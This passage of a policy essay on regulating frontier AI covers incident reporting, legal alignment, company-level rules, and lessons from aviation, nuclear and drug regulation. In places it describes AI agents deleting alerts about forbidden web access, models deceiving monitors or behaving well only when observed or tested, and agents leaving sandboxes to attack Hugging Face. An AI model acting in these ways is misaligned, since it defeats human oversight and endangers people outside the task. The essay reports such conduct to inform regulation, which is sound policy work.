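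The condition about catastrophic risk leaves developers a lot of discretion. If an agent deletes an alert showing that it visited a forbidden website, the developer has to decide whether the deletion materially increases the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A cautious company would report the deletion, but one that preferred not to could defend that choice. The sponsors may still change the wording. They were revising the bill in November, and Broadband Breakfast reports that a new summary had appeared but not the new text.

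The reports wouldn't be easy to interpret even if the developer were completely honest. If a company reports 12 incidents one year and 2 the next, its models may have become more honest, or training may have produced a model that deceives in ways the monitors miss, since training can penalise only the deception that somebody detects. If the monitors caught 60% of incidents in the first year and 10% in the second, there were 20 incidents each year.

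The government would learn more if developers also had to measure how good their monitoring was. A company could plant known examples of deception in its logs, without warning the staff who review them, and report the share that the staff caught. An inspector could easily confirm that this exercise took place. The result would probably overstate how good the monitoring was, since a capable model may deceive in ways that the people planting the examples haven't thought of. But a fall in reports would be more reassuring if the staff were still catching nine out of ten planted examples.

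Legislators should be careful about penalising developers for a high number of incidents. The developer that looks hardest for deception will find the most, so a fine for each case would give an advantage to rivals that look less hard.

### Training systems to follow the law

Some legal scholars favour a more direct approach called legal alignment. Developers would train AI systems to follow the law, so that a system would refuse to break into a computer for much the same reason that it now refuses to break its developer's rules. Kolt and colleagues distinguish three ways to use law in alignment. A system can comply with the content of legal rules, use judges' methods of interpretation when instructions are unclear, or follow legal structures people developed to make their dealings with one another reliable.

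In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) says that scholars have mostly treated law as an umpire for AI, but that it could also be a coach. In his example, a user asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on a day when a motor race has pushed the price to $1,000. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, would direct the assistant to serve the user's interests rather than earn OpenAI a higher commission. Legal methods of interpretation would help it work out whether the user wanted to see the race. Criminal law would stop it from hacking the booking system to get a cheaper room.

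This is attractive because it would give the public more say in how AI systems behave. Developers now train models mostly on policies they write themselves, whereas laws come from institutions the public can influence. An agent that respected computer-crime law would also have stopped when the Australian agency's website denied it access to non-public data.

The law doesn't cover everything people want from an aligned system. Most lies are legal, for example, so a rule against breaking criminal law wouldn't stop a model from misleading its developer. The duties of loyalty and good faith that human agents owe come closer to what is needed. An AI agent working online must also know whose law applies, since the user, developer, server and person affected may be in four different countries. Boeglin considers further objections, including that the law is flawed and that it was made for humans.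 Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a minimum standard for good behaviour and not as a substitute for regulation.

Legal alignment gives a better account of what a model should do. If Congress required developers to train their models to obey the law, an inspector could check that the training had taken place. But proving that it had worked would be as hard as before, because a model might obey the law only when its inputs suggested that a violation would be noticed.

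### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should focus on the companies that develop AI models. They would apply it to any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research, such as $1 billion a year, whatever the properties of its individual models.

Training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that did better than many larger ones at mathematics and programming because it worked through problems before answering. Training it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Lawyers would also have to settle what counts as training compute, such as whether to include failed runs or the computing used to generate training data.

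A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for that property. A spending threshold doesn't have this effect, because a company can't avoid regulation by remaining ignorant about its models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the risk doesn't come from any one model. A spy may steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee may sabotage a safety system. A developer might have one model that acts skilfully on its own but knows little about biological weapons, and a weaker one that has that knowledge. Each might pass its own safety test, yet the two could be dangerous together. They compare developers to banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, which rarely happens to a medicine once it has left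 the factory.

Regulating companies also leaves gaps. A developer could divide its spending among subsidiaries, although courts can treat them as one company and few firms could plausibly claim to be at the frontier. A more serious problem would arise if small firms became able to build very dangerous models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that. American bills mostly mix the two approaches already, by using computing thresholds to define frontier models and then placing duties on companies.

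Rules for companies can replace rules about alignment where safety doesn't depend on the model's honesty. A statute could forbid developers to let a model alter its own monitoring records, and an inspector could check compliance by trying to alter them from the model's account. Officials could also run a drill to test the shutdown mechanism that the AI Kill Switch Act would require. Both rules would give the public some protection even from a badly misaligned model. Human oversight, which Stanovsky and colleagues recommend, works in a similar way, but it weakens as systems get faster. Levy and Perl cite research showing that people who supervise rapid automated decisions catch only some of the errors and tend to trust the machine too much.

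These rules are a poor substitute when someone has to decide whether to trust a model with work that nobody can fully check. Suppose an executive has 3,000 clean test results for a model and is considering whether to let it supervise other models. A statute can require her to read the evidence, record her reasons and disclose them to a regulator, and can punish her for lying. None of this would show her whether the model recognised the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that detecting dangerous behaviour and measuring the risk would remain difficult under their approach.

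Better rules about decisions might still have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, even though they would not have made the agents better aligned. OpenAI resumed testing in July without acting on the warning signs from late May. A statute could have forbidden the company to resume until a named executive with the power to keep the agents switched off had reviewed every recent report of unauthorised internet access. An inspector could have proved a breach from the company's own records.

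## What aviation, nuclear power and medicines show

Aircraft manufacturers, nuclear operators and drug companies have to persuade a public authority that a product or plant is safe enough before they sell or operate it, but American frontier AI developers don't. Supporters of requiring this for AI often cite these older industries, and opponents reply that AI is too different for the comparison to help. Some of the best-known numbers in the debate also don't measure what people think they do.

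### One in a billion flight hours

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in the aircraft. The main rule on aircraft systems requires any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), interprets this as an average probability of about one in a billion per hour of flight.

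The limit applies separately to each failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls. If 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring even once in that time.

British officials worked out the figure for Concorde and for the general rules that followed it:

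1. In the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one in every million flight hours.
2. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused about 10% of these accidents, and concluded that such faults should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours.
3. Adding up every possible catastrophic failure proved impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 of them and gave each an equal share of the total, which is one in a billion.

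The 10% was a rough estimate and the 100 was an assumption. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, so decades of flying support it better than the original reasoning does. The agency doesn't treat it as a target for the accident rate, because it covers only failures that engineers can control statistically.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours before selling it, so designers list what could go wrong with each function and grade the consequences. A "major" failure, which might injure passengers or overload the crew, must not occur more than about once in 100,000 hours, and a "hazardous" one, which might kill a few people, no more than about once in 10 million. Designers must also show that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, almost regardless of how unlikely that fault is.

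This second requirement lets engineers work with failure rates they can measure. Suppose a crash requires both a main component and its backup to fail. If inspections ensure that the backup is broken no more than one-thousandth of the time, the main component can fail once in a million hours and the combination still meets the limit. But multiplying the two figures is valid only if the failures are independent, so designers must also check whether a single fire, leak or maintenance error could disable both.

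The method doesn't work for everything on board. Complex software has too many possible states to test them all, so the FAA instead accepts evidence of a disciplined development process, with stricter checks where a malfunction would be worse. It also considers the probability of errors by pilots or mechanics infeasible to calculate. Levy and Perl argue that aviation proves numerical safety limits are possible for very complex systems. That is true of systems whose parts have known failure rates, but an AI model is more like the software and the pilot.

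### What the British nuclear limits measure

Nobody in Britain may install or operate a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The country's numerical limits on risk began with a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The inquiry's 1986 report recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk to workers and the public was tolerable, and HSE (1988) did so.

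Debates about AI often cite two numbers from nuclear regulation, 1 in 10,000 a year and 1 in 1,000,000 a year. In ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), they refer to one person's chance of dying in a given year because of radiation from accidents at the site, though they are easy to mistake for the permitted chance of a reactor accident. The regulator normally considers a risk above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable, and it doesn't press for improvements when the risk is below 1 in 1,000,000.

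The difference is large. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a severe release, and a particular neighbour would have a 1 in 200 chance of dying if it happened. Her risk is 1 in 2 million a year, which is below even the lower limit. Yet many people would take 1 in 10,000, the chance of the release itself, to be the upper limit on accidents.

A measure of one person's risk also doesn't reflect how many people share it, so inspectors use a separate measure for accidents that would kill 100 people or more, immediately or eventually. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, sets the upper level at 1 in 100,000 a year for a whole site and the lower at 1 in 10 million. The American AI bills define catastrophes of roughly similar size but set no limit on how likely one may be.

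British law requires an operator to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable at every level, so it can't stop once its calculated risk is below the upper limit. Inspectors use the numbers mainly to decide where to spend their time. An existing plant above the upper limit may keep running if its operator shows that no reasonable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise inspectors should consider shutting it down. The draft renames the lower limit a "regulatory focus level", because ONR doesn't want operators to treat it as a target.

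### The safety case

A British nuclear operator must also produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its activity is safe enough in a stated setting. It might claim, for example, that it can cool a reactor after losing outside power. It would argue that it has four generators in separate buildings and needs only one. The evidence would include test records and an analysis of what could disable all four at once.

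The operator writes the safety case, because the regulator wants the people running the plant to understand its dangers. Under the ONR draft, the case must set operating limits, state uncertainties and allow a margin for them. It must cover every stage from design to decommissioning, and the operator must revise it when the plant or the evidence changes. For a proposed French-designed reactor, EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results* compares the calculated risks with the regulator's numerical targets, but it is only one chapter of a much longer safety case.

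Two parts of the British approach seem particularly useful for AI. When the possible harm is great or the risk is poorly understood, inspectors may focus on how bad an accident could be instead of relying on an estimate of how likely it is. An operator must also justify any temporary period of unusual risk, with extra monitoring and a way to regain control. Arguing that the period will be short isn't enough. OpenAI's July test, with its reduced safeguards, was such a period. A safety case for it would have had to explain what would happen if the agents got out of their sandboxes and who would notice.

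In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that developers submit a similar case before a large training run. The run might eventually need regulators' approval, as some biological experiments and rocket launches do.

A safety case can also create false confidence unless somebody is trying to find out where it is wrong. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that it was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe anyway. Japan's nuclear industry had a similar weakness before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable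 knowledge behind the industry's formal compliance.

### How medicines reach patients

In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test it for safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but a manufacturer could start selling the drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days.

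Under the 1938 system, a drug was approved automatically if the FDA missed its deadline, and thalidomide nearly reached the American market this way. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the company's application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval and required evidence that a drug works. The missed-deadline rule in OpenAI's proposal for federal testing would bring back something close to the 1938 system, except that the testers couldn't block a release even if they met the deadline.

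A new drug now goes through stages that expose more people as the evidence improves:

1. The company tests the drug in laboratories and on animals, then sends the results and a trial plan to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the trial from starting.
2. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and looks mainly at safety and dosage.
3. Phase 2 gives the drug to as many as several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has.
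4. Phase 3 typically compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients.
5. The company applies for approval, and FDA staff examine the data before deciding whether anyone may sell the drug.

Even the largest of these trials can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a given side effect, it could still affect up to about 1 in 1,000 people, and probably no more, by the arithmetic used earlier for clean AI tests. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a later trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The FDA therefore collects reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, and it can demand further studies or withdraw approval.

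The FDA has no general number for acceptable risk. It weighs a drug's benefits against its harms for a particular use, so it may approve a cancer treatment with side effects it would never accept in a headache pill. The FRONTIER Act's standard is similar in requiring a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It differs in that a patient who takes a drug usually gets both the benefit and the risk, and has agreed to them, whereas an AI model can endanger people who never agreed to the risk, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

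### Five questions for each industry

| | Airliners (US) | Nuclear power (UK) | Medicines (US) | Frontier AI (US) | Frontier AI (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the risk tolerance? | The FAA, under a general duty from Congress | The regulator, within a general legal duty | The FDA, drug by drug, under standards set by Congress | The developer | The developer, which must justify it; the Commission can overrule it |
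| Who must prove safety? | The manufacturer | The operator | The company | Nobody, before release | The developer must assess and reduce risk, but needs no prior approval |
| Who checks? | The FAA and manufacturers' employees acting for it | The regulator's inspectors | FDA reviewers and inspectors | Mostly the developer; in Illinois, an auditor from 2028 | The AI Office |
| Who can stop the activity? | The FAA | The regulator | The FDA, from the first human trial onwards | Mostly the developer; federal officials have used export controls | The Commission, within the EU market |
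| Who pays for oversight? | Mainly passengers and taxpayers; manufacturers pay the employees who act for the FAA | Almost entirely the operators | Companies' fees and taxpayers | Mostly taxpayers; developers pay the Illinois auditor | Mainly EU taxpayers |

Of these industries, American frontier AI developers face the least demanding rules on proving safety and getting permission. Like companies in the other industries, they pay for some of their own oversight, but it matters whether a company can choose who checks it. A British nuclear operator pays the regulator's charges but doesn't choose its inspectors. A drug company pays the FDA more than $4 million to review a full application and can't take it to another reviewer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would choose the verifier it pays. The FAA's arrangement was even closer to self-regulation, because some of the people checking on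 its behalf worked for Boeing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. These employees apply the FAA's rules, but the manufacturers pay and manage them.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s aircraft, in March 2017. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

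By then the FAA had delegated most of the certification of the MAX to Boeing's employees, including work on the flight controls that MCAS operated. During development, Boeing had also changed the software so that it could move the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and so that it would also work at low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not.

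Boeing had graded an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests hadn't reproduced the confusing alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. Investigators for a House committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA.

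The grade mattered because the rules permit a major failure 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and they allow a single fault to cause a major failure but not a catastrophic one. If Boeing had graded the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor. The one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures did not prevent the crashes because nobody applied it to the failure that caused them.

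Levy and Perl repeat a claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under aviation's main software standard. Even if this is right, it is only limited reassurance, because software can work as designed and still be dangerous, as Boeing's MCAS did. An AI developer could likewise follow a flawed safety framework faithfully.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act:

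- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act on the controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with their work.
- For critical design features, the FAA may not delegate key findings until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave.
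- Manufacturers must run safety management systems, which are organised procedures for finding and reducing hazards. FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) put this requirement into a rule.

The Act also led the FAA to ask for clearer records of how systems can fail and how long pilots take to respond. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, though nobody died. The aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. The 2020 reforms, which dealt mostly with the approval of designs, did not prevent this manufacturing failure.

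Delegation was only part of the problem, because some FAA staff knew about the larger MCAS movements but the agency didn't put the information together. The most dangerous part of the MAX was a late change to a familiar product, so the case is a warning for any scheme that lets a developer treat a new model as a minor update. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, but the developer would still need to tell it about changes made after its assessment began.

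### Whether AI is too different

The strongest objection to the comparison is that the risks of AI are harder to measure. The officials who worked on Concorde started with an estimate of how often aircraft crashed, but nobody has a similar figure for loss of control over AI. There is no agreed way to measure alignment, as there is for radiation doses and drug side effects, and no theory connects a model's test results to its later behaviour.

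The older regimes also depend on a defined use. A company tests a drug for a particular disease, and an aircraft has known limits on speed and altitude. Ziosi and colleagues explain that ordinary risk management begins by setting out a system's intended purpose, its operating conditions and its foreseeable misuse. What a general-purpose model can do also depends on the instructions and tools that people give it later. A model that a regulator approved for answering questions might be far more dangerous with access to a bank's computers.

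Slow rulemaking is another difficulty. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the latest revision of the aircraft rules, replaced criteria that dated from 1970. It came 14 years after a working group recommended consistent criteria, and it also answered safety recommendations that the NTSB made in 1999. An AI rule that took 14 years to finish would be useless. But while the old criteria were in force, the FAA regulated new kinds of flight controls by writing "special conditions", which apply to a single design with unusual features. An AI regulator could do the same if it had enough staff to write the conditions quickly.

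A further objection is that AI can cause harm before release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and Belfield notes that people often learn what a model can do only after training it. This is a good argument against checking models only at release, but it doesn't distinguish AI from the older industries, which also need permission before their products reach the public. If anything, the comparison suggests that AI law starts too late. A drug company needs clearance before the first human trial, a nuclear operator needs a licence before it installs a reactor, and even a prototype aircraft needs permission for test flights.

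Early regulators also had little data. Britain began licensing commercial nuclear sites in 1959 but didn't publish its guidelines on tolerable risk until 1988. In 1938 Congress made drug companies submit evidence of safety, a decade before British researchers published the first modern randomised trial. In both cases the government put the burden of proof on companies before good measurements existed. Better ones came later, partly because companies now needed them.

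This history shows that a regulator can start work without a numerical limit, but not that AI developers will soon find good evidence, because the early regulators knew more about the hazards they regulated. In 1959, scientists already understood how radiation injures people and could measure it with simple instruments.

### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, which for AI may be most of the time. Suppose developers finish 20 models, 18 harmless and two dangerous. Tests clear 10 of the harmless ones and identify one of the dangerous ones. The results are inconclusive for the other nine, one of which is dangerous.

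If the government must prove danger, developers can release 19 models, including a dangerous one. If developers must prove safety, they can release only the 10 that the tests cleared. This keeps both dangerous models off the market but also holds back eight harmless ones. Whether the second rule is better depends on how much harm the dangerous model released under the first would do, and how useful the eight harmless ones would be.

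Representative Jayapal's charter plan puts the burden of proof on the company, while the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders put it on the government. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring a developer to justify a new training run or release in advance, and requiring the government to have strong evidence before it shuts down a model that people already rely on.

Putting the burden on developers would encourage them to invest in better tests, because each model whose safety was uncertain would cost them money. But if no developer can meet the standard of proof, the requirement amounts to a ban. Officials might instead accept weak safety cases so that the industry could continue, and their approval would then give the public little assurance.

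### The cost of too much caution

Critics say that drug and nuclear regulators became so cautious that people died as a result. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 reforms, and concluded that consumers were worse off overall. Some of the decline had other causes. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were less strict. They reported in 1978 that the productivity of drug research had fallen in both countries, but considerably further in the United States, which suggests that regulation caused part of the decline.

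Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers and, in return, the FDA had to meet target dates for its reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had taken away at most about 56,000. Slow reviews had therefore been shortening patients' lives, and the FDA reduced the delay by hiring more staff while keeping the burden of proof on the companies.

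The target dates seem to have done harm too. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found, also in 2008, that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed parts of their analysis. If Carpenter's team is right, reviewers who hurry to meet a deadline miss safety problems, even though a drug does not automatically go on sale when the deadline passes.

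For nuclear power, the possible harm from caution is larger but harder to attribute. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. Rules that stop a reactor from being built can therefore cause deaths too. American reactors became much more expensive as the rules tightened, but in 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as supervising workers. They attributed only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings to safety rules.

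A UK government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton argued in November 2025 that overly complex and cautious regulation had helped make Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear power. The duty to reduce risk wherever reasonably practicable has no natural end point, since somebody can usually suggest another pump or study. The lower limit in the ONR draft is supposed to provide an end point, as long as the operator's risk estimate is credible.

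An AI regulator would be under similar pressure to delay. Officials who approve a model that causes a disaster will face a public inquiry, but if they delay a useful model by a year, nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. The drug evidence supports giving reviewers enough staff, and the nuclear experience supports setting a risk level below which they stop requiring further reductions. Neither remedy is fully available for frontier AI yet, because nobody can credibly estimate whether a model's risk is below that level.

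## How much risk is acceptable, and to which public

Even a regulator that could estimate a model's risk exactly would have to decide how much of it the public should bear. Suppose it knew that a new model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe that cost $1 trillion. If the law capped the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, the regulator would reject the model. If the law required only that benefits exceed expected losses, the regulator would approve it, because the expected loss is $30 billion. If the law required the consent of the people exposed, the decision would depend on them or their representatives.

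### A numerical ceiling

A risk ceiling is the highest acceptable chance of a given harm, like the limits that aviation and nuclear regulators set. Its main attraction is that a developer can't get permission for more risk by promising more benefits.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from AI become intolerable, and 27 countries and the European Union said they would define such thresholds too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that both pledges called for input from a range of trusted actors. Numerical thresholds have been slow to appear, both in the company frameworks that SaferAI scored and in regulation.

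A ceiling also has to specify whether it limits each developer's risk or the whole industry's. If each of five developers may run a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe every year, the public faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000, which adds up to about 1 in 100 over 20 years. A single ceiling for the whole industry would keep the total from rising with the number of developers, but officials would then have to divide the permitted risk among competing companies.

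Estimating the risk is harder than setting the ceiling. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may span a very broad range, and they recommend a margin of safety. Suppose the ceiling is 1 in 10,000, and credible estimates for a model run from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000. A developer using a middle estimate of 1 in 20,000 could release the model, while a regulator using the highest estimate would block it. When estimates differ this much, the choice of estimate can matter more than the exact ceiling.

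### The FRONTIER Act's test

The FRONTIER Act compares benefits with risks instead. Under the text before the US House of Representatives, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The bill contains no formula, but the natural reading is that expected benefits must exceed the expected loss. If *B* is the expected benefit, *L* the loss in a catastrophe and *p* its probability, then

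*p* × *L* < *B*, so *p* < *B* / *L*.

If the benefits are $50 billion and the possible loss is $1 trillion, any chance of catastrophe below 5% passes the test. That 5% limit is 500 times the ceiling of 1 in 10,000.

The limit depends on the estimate of benefits. An economist who counted only what the model added to existing ones might put its benefits at $5 billion, which would lower the limit to 0.5%. A developer that credited the model with future medical discoveries might claim $500 billion, which would raise the limit to 50%. Nobody could check either figure at release, because the benefits would still be in the future. Two honest verifiers could therefore use the bill's standard to reach limits a hundred times apart, although Fathom praises the bill for holding developers and verifiers to one public standard.

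ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill leaves the cost-benefit analysis to companies, even though they have a strong incentive to release risky systems. This slightly overstates the problem for the very largest developers, whose licensed verifiers must also apply the cost-benefit test. The objection is fair for the middle tier, where auditors check only compliance and nobody outside the company routinely applies the test.

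The comparison also counts all of a model's benefits but only its catastrophic risks. If the same model enabled $60 billion of fraud in thousands of small cases, it would do more harm than good, but the fraud would not count because no single case caused $1 billion in damage. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so a verifier could ignore the danger of an accident in a lawful military project.

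The test also doesn't require developers to make cheap improvements. A $10 million safeguard that cut the model's chance of catastrophe from 3% to 1% would prevent an expected loss of $20 billion, but the developer could leave it out because the model passes without it. British nuclear law would require a plant operator to add a comparable safeguard.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in policing, to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, call this unworkable because a developer can always add one more measure. When the Commission insisted on a similarly strict rule for medical devices, some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost-benefit analyses in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer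 a duty to take reasonable measures, with open debate about costs and benefits and input from regulators and the people affected. If Congress added this duty to the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to justify leaving out the $10 million safeguard even if its model already passed.

The bill's test also doesn't depend on who receives the benefits. The limit would be 5% whether the $50 billion reached a billion people as $50 each or all went to shareholders. Economists sometimes defend adding up gains and losses this way by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. But the bill doesn't require compensation, and after a $1 trillion catastrophe the developer wouldn't have the money to pay it.

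The result depends even more on whose deaths count. American agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. At $10 million each, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. The test would then allow a model with $50 billion in benefits only if its chance of killing everyone were no more than 1 in 1.6 million. If a verifier counted only the 340 million people in the United States, the limit would be about 1 in 68,000. The bill's definition of a catastrophe doesn't exclude foreigners, but it doesn't specify how to value lives.

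### Comparing a model with what already exists

Developers often want regulators to consider only a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to those that already exist. This is reasonable up to a point, since stopping a model from explaining how to make a poison protects hardly anyone if a library book already explains it. The FRONTIER Act applies this reasoning to information that people can already find in a substantially similar form, but only if they can find it in a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

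That exception is important because a marginal test can let the total risk climb. Suppose existing models create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and a regulator approves any new model that raises the chance by no more than a tenth of its current level. Ten approved models can raise the yearly chance to 2.6%, and twenty can raise it to 6.7%.

Two rivals about to release equally dangerous models could also each say, truthfully, that its own release makes little difference because people could get the same help from the other. Anthropic's older policy relied on similar reasoning in its exception for cases where rivals had weaker safeguards.

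The FRONTIER Act may not fully prevent this. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if the help "is not publicly available", and that phrase doesn't exclude help from other AI models. A developer could therefore argue that a rival's free model had already made the help public. The sponsors could fix this by repeating the exception.

Raman and colleagues recommend judging increases in risk against an appropriate base case. A fixed base case, such as what people could do without AI, would stop risk from rising gradually. But once someone had published a dangerous model that could not be withdrawn, a regulator using the fixed base case would keep rejecting later models that added no danger, and the public would lose the benefits of those models for little gain in safety.

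### Imposing risk without consent

People seem to tolerate much more danger when they choose it. In a 1969 article in *Science*, the engineer Chauncey Starr compared death rates and economic benefits for activities such as skiing, smoking and using electricity. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that bring similar benefits. If policy followed that ratio, the limit on risk from AI would have to be far below the risks that skiers accept.

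Starr's ratio is weak evidence, though, because he inferred what people find acceptable from what they put up with. Someone may live beside a chemical plant because she can't afford to move. When Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked a group of Americans directly in 1978, the participants thought many common activities should be safer.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, although other considerations can override it. He considers it a mistake to add up benefits and risks across society, because doing so lets one person's gain cancel another's danger, even if the endangered person receives none of the gain.

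It is less obvious what is wrong with imposing a risk that never leads to harm. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that it takes away safe options. If someone hides traps in a field and a walker misses them all, she is unhurt, but she had fewer safe ways to cross than she was entitled to. A sceptic can reply that she lost nothing she would have noticed. That reply is fairly convincing for a few traps in a large field, but much less so for a worldwide danger that leaves no safe route.

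Requiring consent from everyone exposed to a risk would rule out ordinary activities like driving. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians, so one objector could keep all cars off the road. Hansson therefore doesn't give each person a veto. He thinks exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Roads arguably qualify, since drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone benefits from being able to travel or receive goods.

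Frontier AI fits this condition less well. A few companies impose the risk, and most of the people exposed to it impose no comparable risk on them. Hansson's condition applies to each person, so supporters can't show that it is met just by pointing to the hundreds of millions of people who use AI or the many others who would benefit from new medicines. A farmer who gains nothing from AI may face the same danger as a developer's largest shareholder. Developers could come closer to meeting the condition by sharing more of the gains or by reducing the danger to people who receive none.

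Elections are the usual substitute for individual consent. A legislature can authorise a risk on everyone's behalf, and voters can replace its members if they disagree. This substitute is weaker than consent, because a majority can impose a danger on a minority that gains little from it. It also works badly if legislators don't know what they have authorised. By passing the FRONTIER Act, Congress would approve a method of comparing benefits with risks. A verifier could later work out that this method meant accepting a 5% chance of catastrophe, which few members would have voted for openly.

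### What the public and experts want

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a survey of US adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. Of those surveyed, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". About 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

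The wording made human control easy to support because it didn't mention what people might have to give up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) shows that people do see a drawback to human control. In that survey of 2,051 adults, also in September, very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

Americans are less sure who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The margin of error was three points, so the top three were nearly level. The poll took place before the incidents of 2026, so support for the industry may since have fallen. In an early 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, cited in *Unpacking the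 Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), 65% of respondents, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

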